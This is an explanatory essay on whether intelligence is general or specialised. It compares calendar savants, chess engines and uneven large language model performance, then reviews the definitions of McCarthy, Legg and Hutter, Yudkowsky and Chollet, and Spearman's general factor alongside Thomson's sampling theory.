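# Whether intelligence is general or specialised, in people and in machines

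## What it means to call intelligence general or specialised

People and AI systems do some things well and others badly, and researchers disagree about how to describe such minds. Some think a mind has a single general intelligence that it applies to every problem, while others think it has a collection of special abilities, each suited to its own kind of problem. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century, mostly over the results of mental tests. The argument has revived because AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part is about what "general" means. Some writers also doubt that "intelligence" is a good word for what either view describes.

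### Three hard cases

Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player on an ordinary laptop. It takes in a chess position and returns a move, and does nothing else.

A savant is a person with a mental disability and one skill far beyond the ordinary. Horwitz, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1965), in *Identical Twin-"Idiot Savants"-Calendar Calculators*, described identical twins aged 24, George and Charles, who could name the weekday of a date without paper or apparent effort. George correctly placed 15 February 2002, then almost forty years ahead, on a Friday. The twins had IQs between 60 and 70, where the average is 100, and had lived in institutions since the age of nine. Horwitz, Deming and Winter (1969), in *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants, Experts with the Calendar*, tested each twin on about 300 dates. George got 292 right and 10 wrong. Charles, who was reliable only within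 the twentieth century, got 97 right and 194 wrong. George Widener, profiled in CBS News' *Meet a calendar savant*, has the same skill but can live independently.

The AI case concerns large language models, which are neural networks, or programs with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to converse, write code and solve problems. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems. According to a description quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), professors and postdocs wrote these problems as short research projects. Mathematicians also use another OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that such tools now regularly solve problems that had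 resisted leading mathematicians for decades.

Yet many models have wrongly answered a simple question about a car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, told each model that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. GPT-5.2 chose walking all ten times, and only five of the 53 models chose driving every time. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5 per cent chose driving.

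This last case combines a mathematical success and an everyday failure from different models, since Wunderlich ran his test in early 2026 and his list includes neither Astra nor Sol. The case has also weakened because newer models come close to people on questions of this type. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a score of 81.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, against 83.7 per cent for people, though only nine people took the test. The nearest thing to evidence of both the success and the failure in a single model is a commentator's verdict. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote in November 2026 that the newest Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

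### Tasks, skills and abilities

A task is anything an individual can attempt and an observer can score, such as naming a weekday or winning a game of chess. A skill is competence at one task or a narrow family of tasks. An ability, such as arithmetical ability, is broader, and researchers infer it from performance on many tasks that seem to draw on it.

George's case shows that a person can be very good at a skill while having little of the general ability it seems to require. The calendar repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks. The date 16 October 32011 therefore falls on the same weekday as 16 October 2011. Horwitz and colleagues concluded in 1969 that George used this fact by subtracting multiples of 400 until he reached a year he had memorised. But when they asked him how many times 400 goes into 3150, he could not work it out.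 He did know some arithmetic. The 1965 report claimed that neither twin could add single digits, but later tests showed that George, at least, could add 39 and 27 in his head by moving one across to make 40 and 26.

A capability profile lists how well a person or system does on each of a set of tasks or abilities. Each entry is high or low only relative to a baseline, usually the performance of some human group.

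For AI systems, the tasks mostly come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score different systems. The score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions while it works. Changing the harness can change the score a great deal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with one that rival developers cannot use. Anyone drawing up Astra's capability profile has to choose between these scores.

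### How wide and how even one profile is

Asking whether the chess program Stockfish is general most naturally means asking how many tasks it can do and how evenly it performs across them. Answering this doesn't require comparing Stockfish with other chess programs, and how good it is at chess is a separate question.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish an individual's capability, the level it reaches, from its generality, the way its performance spreads over tasks. A savant has high capability in one area. By contrast, an assistant that could do a very wide range of tasks, all of them simple, would be general without being very intelligent.

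An agent that scores more evenly across tasks is not necessarily more general. In an example from the same paper, two agents each answer 24 questions, four in each of six tasks, and both average 0.625. One gets some questions right in every task but misses every question in one subject. The other fails two tasks completely, but it answers the easy questions consistently and does worse only as they become hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider the second agent more general, because they count an agent as fully general if it covers all the tasks up to the same level of difficulty, wherever that level lies.

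That proposal depends heavily on what "difficulty" means. Research mathematics is difficult for people and the car wash question is not, so a model that manages the mathematics but fails the car wash question looks very uneven on a human scale of difficulty. This unevenness in an AI system's profile, compared with that of humans, is usually called jaggedness. Ranking tasks by how hard they are for language models would give the same model a smoother profile.

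Ability can also be uneven within one subject. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* reports an experiment in which Sol Ultra estimated, before attempting each of 100 research-level problems, its chance of finding a proof or a counterexample. The estimates were much too high, although the model was more likely to solve the problems to which it gave better odds. Solving problems and forecasting which ones it will solve are separate abilities, and the model has them to different degrees.

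### Whether abilities correlate across individuals

A psychologist who calls intelligence general often means that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. This is a claim about correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. The correlation is positive when people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other. A related measure, the standard deviation, describes how widely scores spread around their average and provides a unit for how far a score lies from that average.

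A correlation of this kind is compatible with unevenness in every single person. Here are invented scores for three people on three tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Route-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Cleo | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 12.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

All the correlations are positive: 0.87 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.87 between vocabulary and route-finding, and 0.50 between arithmetic and route-finding. Ana scores higher than Cleo in all three. But everyone in the table does better in some areas than in others. Ben is 10 points below average in arithmetic and 10 above in route-finding, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Ana is twice as far above average in arithmetic as in route-finding, and Cleo is twice as far below average in route-finding as in arithmetic.

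Correlations within a group do not reveal a weakness that the whole group shares. If a harder route-finding test lowered everyone's score in the group by 30 points, the correlations and each person's distance from the group's average would stay the same. Compared with people in another town who still scored 70 on the harder test, however, all three would be weak at route-finding.

Even scores within each person guarantee correlation across people only in an extreme case. If each person scored exactly the same on all three tests, and the three people differed in level, every correlation would be 1. Correlation across people, however, does not guarantee that any one person's scores are even.

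In real human data the correlations are overwhelmingly positive, a finding known as the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single statistical dimension, called the general factor or g, typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe g as "populational": it characterises a sample of people and does not measure how general any one person's intelligence is. Test designers also remove questions that everyone passes or everyone fails, because those questions don't distinguish between people. Anything that all humans can do therefore contributes nothing to g, however much of human intelligence it makes up.

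Writing about AI often confuses the group with the individual. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in humans, but that this fails in AI. Her claim about humans is about correlation across people, while her evidence about AI is mostly about single systems that solve one problem and fail a similar one. The results of such systems could still correlate strongly with each other if they all fail the same problems.

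Marcus makes a stronger point in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* when he objects to inferring from Astra's mathematics that it must be good at everything. People who score high in mathematics are more likely to score high in other areas, but this is only weak evidence that the same is true of a machine.

### Whether one mechanism or many produces them

Correlated scores on intelligence tests do not show that one thing in the head causes them all. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) illustrates this with an analogy to physical fitness. If many people took a wide range of physical tests, the results would very probably all correlate, and one could extract a physical g factor and call it fitness. Lung capacity might account for some of it. But few would conclude that the body has a single organ of fitness, and a body with many specialised parts would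 produce the same correlations if those parts shared a blood supply.

Inferring many separate mechanisms from an uneven profile is no safer. A language model is a single network, yet it can perform very differently on tasks that look alike to a person. The car wash failure suggests how this happens. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a controlled version with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings of the question. The models' preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. Masking or contradicting the distance pushed every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models behaved as if they were applying a rule about short distances regardless of the errand.

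A model that fails a common-sense question may still have the relevant knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested twelve models on 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the misleading framing and asked again, the models usually supplied the fact they had just ignored. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a model fail, so their percentages do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The framing result is more useful here, because a low score in a capability profile cannot by itself show whether a system lacks an ability or has it and does not apply it.

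### What range of tasks is meant

The chess program Stockfish can handle any legal chess position, including ones that have never occurred before, so it is fully general across chess positions. It looks specialised only because most people have a wider range of problems in mind, though they seldom state which range they mean.

The largest range in serious use is all computable tasks, those that some program could in principle specify. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built their formal definition of intelligence on this range. Their informal wording, which *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) quotes, is more modest and refers to goals in "a wide range of environments". A narrower range is the tasks that humans can do, and on that range people are the standard example of general intelligence almost by definition. It is much less clear that they are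 general over all computable tasks, and Chollet asks whether human g is universal or a broad but still fairly specialised ability.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that there is no "general task" on which to test anyone, so the idea of a truly general AI is incoherent unless somebody specifies what "general" covers. This objection is sound against unqualified uses of the word, but weaker against a claim that states its range. For example, the claim that a system "does most of what people do, about as well as they do it" is somewhat vague but can still be tested.

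Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI with broad human-level ability. Definitions differ in the range of tasks they cover, and that range can decide whether a system qualifies. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI, Live Science reported. The same month, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, had Astra and three other leading models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot. The models received camera frames and sent back steering and speed commands, and the car could keep moving while they computed. Each model had up to three attempts. Astra completed the course on its second, and no other attempt by any model got past the halfway point. This result bears on Brockman's suggestion only if AGI must cover the range of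 things that ordinary adults learn to do, rather than just work at a computer. Slow driving around cones is well inside that wider range, and three of the four models could not do it.

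## Definitions of intelligence and whether narrow skill counts

People who agree about what the chess program Stockfish does can still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they define the word differently. According to the blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Shane Legg once collected 71 definitions, including 35 by psychologists and 18 by AI researchers.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by which tasks a system must cover and whether it must do them or be able to learn them. The best-known definitions of intelligence itself differ on the same questions. Some define it as success at any goal, others as success across a very wide range of goals, and others as how efficiently a system learns.

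### Success at any goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world," a definition that Legg and Hutter (2007) reproduce in *Universal Intelligence*. The word "computational" excludes physical advantages, such as a runner's long legs. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. His definition doesn't require more than one goal. Stockfish has one goal, winning at chess, and achieves it purely by computation, so by this definition it is intelligent at chess.

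McCarthy wanted more than this from AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* cites a paraphrase of his view in which the field aims at machines that do tasks nobody prepared them for. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, gave a description in 1968 that fits the narrow reading better. He called AI the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which would include playing chess.

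The psychologist Howard Gardner also divides intelligence by domain, but he requires more than success at a task. As Legg and Hutter describe his theory, the components of human intelligence are separate enough to be different intelligences, and he uses the structure of the brain to identify them. He lists seven: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, intra-personal (understanding oneself) and inter-personal (understanding others). Calendar calculation would count as an eighth only if it were a separate component of the mind, however good somebody was at it. The positive correlations between scores on different mental tests pose a difficulty for his theory.

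If intelligence is defined as success at any goal, it is very common. A thermostat achieves the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, so by this definition it has a little intelligence. Defenders of the definition can accept this, since McCarthy allowed for degrees of intelligence. The chess engine Stockfish is a harder case for them, because it counts as highly intelligent but cannot play draughts.

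### Success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter built their definition to exclude machines with only narrow skills. They compared ten definitions by psychologists and found three common features: an individual deals with an environment, has goals, and can't know in advance everything it will meet. They summarised these by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

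They then turned this into mathematics. An agent repeatedly acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 each time. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce and gets a reward for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent needs no language because the reward takes the place of instructions, much as food does when someone trains a dog.

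The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, counting from its first move.
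- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of that length has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of 1/1,048,576. An extra tenth of the available reward in the simpler environment therefore adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's total as a perfect score in the more complex one.

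Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct, which rewards people for assuming the simpler rule. Weighting simple environments more heavily also rewards agents, on average, for assuming the simpler rule, even though that assumption sometimes fails. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who gives you a $10 note each time you say "yes", but who will shoot you if you say it on the thirteenth round. Saying "yes" on that round is still the intelligent choice, because all you know is that it has earned you $10 every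 time.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. It might take a long program to describe but give the full reward whatever the agent does. The weights therefore follow a different scale from the difficulty scale that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used to measure generality.

The weights strongly affect the result, which makes them a natural target for criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A further technical problem, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language with a one-symbol command for the rules of chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and a chess engine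 would score well. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, and expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. To prove that a program is the shortest one for something, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do, so one can keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing that the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

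Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but anyone comparing two actual systems still has no number for either.

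The formula gives narrow skill a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has "very low" universal intelligence, according to Legg and Hutter. It earns a very high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and does badly elsewhere. They compare it with an extremely simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten this learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up basic patterns in a great many environments and so scores higher than Deep Blue.

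Goldfeder and colleagues object that strong ability across all computable environments is impossible with finite resources, and that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability more than adaptability. The first objection counts against universal intelligence as a target for engineers, but a scale can be useful even if no agent can reach the top of it. The second is less convincing, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can earn much reward across many environments only by learning, and it loses reward while it learns.

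### Efficiency and plans that cross domains

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores the resources an agent uses, so an agent that needs a planet-sized computer scores the same as one that gets the same results from a laptop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, disagreed with this approach in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a blog post of 28 October 2008. He defines intelligence as optimisation power, roughly the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes, divided by the resources used or by the amount of prior optimisation needed to produce the system. Evolution has designed eyes and wings, but it took an immense number of trials, so Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards.

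Legg and Hutter had already considered and rejected definitions that include limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. That seems to match how people use the word. But dividing by resources, as Yudkowsky does, better explains why few people would call a program clever if it opens a safe by trying every combination, even though it achieves its goal.

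The term "cross-domain" in his phrase excludes narrow skill. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, considers only legal moves on the board. Telephoning a human opponent at three in the morning would also improve its chances, because the opponent would play worse after a bad night's sleep. To plan that call, a system would have to know about Go, sleep, people and telephones, and combine that knowledge. A system that had mastered each subject separately but could not connect them would still not think of the call.

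A related account of general intelligence compares species. Bees inherit the ability to build hives, and beavers the ability to build dams. Humans inherit neither ability, but a person can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans also learn physics and engineering, for which evolution gave them no specific instincts, while chimpanzees learn nothing comparable. The account defines general intelligence as whatever explains this difference between humans and chimpanzees.

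General intelligence in this sense differs from g, which describes differences among people. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane would want to know how birds stay up, and would learn little from studying why some pigeons fly faster than others. General intelligence also differs from human-level ability, because a mind could learn a much wider range of things than a chimpanzee can and still be less capable than a human. Nor does a general intelligence have to learn everything equally easily, since people find walking far easier to learn than calculus.

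The account depends on different tasks sharing much of their hidden work. Driving a blue car and driving a red car involve almost the same work, so anyone who can do one can do the other, but a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is no closer to recognising cats. The definition doesn't settle which example is more typical of useful tasks. People who think most useful tasks are as closely related as driving the two cars will expect a system that masters one to be close to mastering others, while those who think the noughts and crosses program is more typical will expect narrow systems to stay narrow.

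### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance because developers can raise a system's performance by building in knowledge. For example, an engineer who works out how to solve a type of IQ-test puzzle can write the solution as a program. The program will get the answers right, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which somebody writes a proof.

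Developers can also produce skill by supplying large amounts of data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game while hardly generalising. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

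Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of intelligence only in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability they could have used to learn something else. A machine may have got its skill in another way. Chollet is answering the complaint, sometimes made, that sceptics change the test for intelligence each time machines master a game such as checkers or chess.

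He therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. All three quantities compare lengths of programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does:

- Priors are the share of a task's shortest adequate solution that the system already contains when training starts. They run from 0 to 1, and irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing.
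- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and that is new to it. If a fast learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the fast one has ten steps of experience and the slow one a hundred.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once one has the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that simplest program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

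Chollet illustrates the last quantity with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. To handle new situations, a system may therefore need to keep more information than it needed for past ones.

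For each task, the score is the value placed on reaching the required skill, multiplied by generalisation difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience. Chollet averages this over the training histories that lead to that skill, weighted by their probability, and then over all the tasks in the scope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill at a task after the same experience, 0.3. The first has priors of 0.1 and a difficulty of 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second has priors of 0.5, which reduce its difficulty to 0.2, so its ratio is 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. Built-in knowledge lowers the score because it raises the denominator and lowers the numerator. A system that contains the whole solution from the start has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so its score is 0.

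The most obvious objection to measuring intelligence by learning, rather than by existing skill, is that it can rank a novice above an expert. A machine that left the factory able to diagnose every known disease, repair any engine and teach any school subject would get no credit for those abilities, because it would have nothing left to learn in those areas. A clumsy student doctor who picked up some medicine from a few cases would score higher, yet many people would find it bizarre to call the student more intelligent.

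Chollet accepts that a system which can already do well at a task when it starts "would score poorly", and he does not claim to have found the one true definition. He also thinks performance is the right measure when all one wants is a known task done well, so a patient choosing between the machine and the student should choose the machine. His definition is for cases where nobody can list the tasks in advance. The objection is weaker in these cases, because a machine's makers can't build in every skill it will need if they don't know what those skills are. A new disease, for example, would show whether the machine could do more than its makers had built into it.

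That still doesn't show that learning is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, acknowledges that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion reduces to it. This position seems more reasonable, because when people call a judge or an engineer intelligent, they usually mean that she handles hard cases well, and they seldom know how quickly she learned to do so.

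Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on shortest programs. In practice, he advises comparing only systems with similar starting knowledge and testing them on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. He designed the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, for this purpose.

### Five cases

The table compares how McCarthy's definition (read narrowly), Legg and Hutter's, and Chollet's apply to specific cases. Some entries are necessarily rough.

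| | Success at any goal | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for one task | Intelligent at that task | Very low | Zero |
| Chess engine | Superhuman at chess | Very low | Close to zero |
| Dam-building beaver | Intelligent at building dams | Low, but probably above the chess engine | Little credit for the dam, some for what it learns |
| Calendar savant | Exceptional at dates | Depends almost entirely on his other abilities | Depends on how much practice he needed |
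| Fast learner who knows nothing yet | Not intelligent at anything yet | High | Very high |

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table so large that it held a suitable reply for every point in a conversation, and argued that it would seem intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results, so they would count a gigantic table as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. Yudkowsky's two measures, which divide by resources or by prior optimisation, would both give it a very low score, the second because someone had to work out all those answers. On Chollet's definition, a table of any size scores zero because it never learns anything.

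Neither the beaver nor the chess engine worked out its main skill for itself, since evolution supplied the beaver's and engineers supplied the engine's. But the beaver also finds food and avoids predators, and like other mammals it can learn from rewards. It should therefore have some success in simple environments where the chess engine would fail, though nobody has measured this. Chollet would credit the beaver for coping with a stream unlike any its ancestors met, to the extent that its instincts don't already cover the case.

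George, the calendar savant, is a problem for Chollet's argument about chess. Nobody is born knowing the calendar, so George must have learned his skill, and by the same reasoning he should have a broad ability to learn other things. Inferring general ability from one acquired skill is usually safe for people, but George's trouble with simple division suggests he is an exception. Without knowing how many hours he spent on calendars, we can't tell whether he learned them efficiently or simply practised for years.

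The fast learner scores high on universal intelligence despite knowing nothing, because Legg and Hutter add up reward over the agent's whole time in an environment. It loses only the reward it misses while learning, though that can be a lot. If the available reward starts at a half and halves each round, an agent that needs two rounds to learn loses three quarters of the total. Legg and Hutter raise a similar question when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but the adult avoids mistakes the child will make. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows, which is closer to Chollet's view than their formula first suggests.

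People often say that an AI system is smart at one task and dumb at another. If intelligence is success at any goal, this makes as much sense as saying that someone is good at tennis and bad at golf. Universal intelligence is a single total for the whole agent, so under that definition the remark has to mean that the system earns a lot of reward in some environments and little in others. Two systems with the same total could earn their reward in completely different environments.

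Under Chollet's definition, the remark has to be a claim about learning. He defines intelligence relative to a chosen scope of tasks, so the remark could mean that a model learns mathematics efficiently and everyday errands inefficiently. Supporting that claim requires knowing how much relevant material the model had seen in each area and how far the test went beyond it. A model that solves a hard problem after training on thousands of similar ones has shown less intelligence than one that solves it after seeing three. A FrontierMath score doesn't distinguish between them, and a wrong answer about the car wash doesn't show whether the model learns slowly or had little relevant material to learn from.

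## The general factor in human test scores

The best-known evidence for general intelligence in people doesn't depend on any particular definition of intelligence. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman didn't assume which mental activities counted as intelligence. He collected school marks, teachers' opinions and results from tests of the senses, and calculated how closely they correlated.

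### Spearman's schoolchildren

One group came from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. Spearman ranked the boys in four subjects from their examinations, allowing for age. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. These are the correlations among the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
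|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations in this table are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. Music even correlates more strongly with classics than with the ability to hear differences in pitch.

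Spearman thought such figures understated the connection, because measurement errors weaken correlations. To demonstrate this, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.00, the true correlation between the bands they aimed at.

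Spearman applied the same correction to results from 24 children at a village school in Berkshire. Their measures of intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with their tests of sight, hearing and weight, which the correction raised to about 1. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they draw on "some common fundamental Function". He added in brackets that it might be a group of functions, and much of the later dispute has been about that possibility.

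These samples were far too small to show that the correlation was exactly 1. At the preparatory school, one version of the correction gave 1.04, and no real correlation can exceed 1. The positive correlations themselves have held up much better. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes them as a robust finding across many populations and kinds of mental test.

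### How one factor produces the correlations

Spearman's model divides each test score into two parts:

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g is the person's level of general ability. Each test has its own specific part, which includes measurement error. If scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average, the loading is the correlation between the test and g. The specific parts are unrelated to each other and to g, so g is all that two tests have in common. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings.

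If tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between A and B is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The correlation between any other pair is also the product of their loadings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.56 | | |
| C | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent for these four tests. The average is 43.5 per cent, within the 40 to 50 per cent that psychologists usually report. Principal component analysis, a related technique, would give a higher average of about 57 per cent for the same tests because it doesn't separate out the specific parts.

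Researchers see only the correlations and use factor analysis, a family of methods, to work back to the loadings. In this example, multiplying A's correlation with B by its correlation with C, then dividing by the correlation between B and C, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of A's loading. Using D instead of C gives the same answer. With real data the answers differ slightly, so researchers use factor analysis to find the loadings that fit best overall.

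The table has another regularity, which Spearman took as a sign of a general factor. A's correlations with C and D are both 8/7 of B's. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson described a perfect hierarchy as one with a constant ratio between any two columns. The correlations between Spearman's schoolboys' scores come fairly close to this. French's correlations with classics, mathematics, pitch and music are 1.06, 1.05, 1.20 and 1.12 times those of English. Spearman had proved that a general factor would produce a perfect hierarchy if no smaller groups of tests shared anything extra, but not that only a general factor could produce one.

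### The same correlations without a general ability

Thomson used dice to show that overlapping causes could produce a hierarchy without a general factor. In his mature theory, the mind contains a great many small independent processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them at random. People differ in the strength of each bond, but having one strong bond makes a person no more likely to have another.

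Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, of which test A draws 64 per cent and test B draws 49 per cent. About 49 per cent of A's 6,400 bonds will also be among B's, so the tests should share 3,136. If every bond varies equally between people, the expected correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general rule that the expected correlation equals the square root of the product of the two tests' shares. If C draws 36 per cent of the bonds and D draws 25 per cent, all six correlations match those from Spearman's model. A factor analysis would then yield a general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. This factor would correspond to a person's average strength over all 10,000 bonds, which would be a useful summary of the person but not an ability they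 used to solve anything.

Tredoux, who defends Spearman, replies that the model only divides general ability into parts, because every bond must be able to contribute to any test, and the share of bonds a test draws on plays the same role as the test's loading on g. He is right that chance alone doesn't produce the general factor, although Thomson sometimes wrote as if it did. But a total of 10,000 independent bonds is still not a single ability. Two people could have the same total with few strengths in common, and no single property of the brain would match it.

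The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to sampling theory, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. If tests with high loadings draw on many bonds, they should be complex, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Similar tests should share many bonds and so correlate strongly, but repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves others intact, but if abilities drew on randomly overlapping bonds, it should impair nearly all of them. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, also cited evidence that some abilities are independent and judged the theory "probably wrong".

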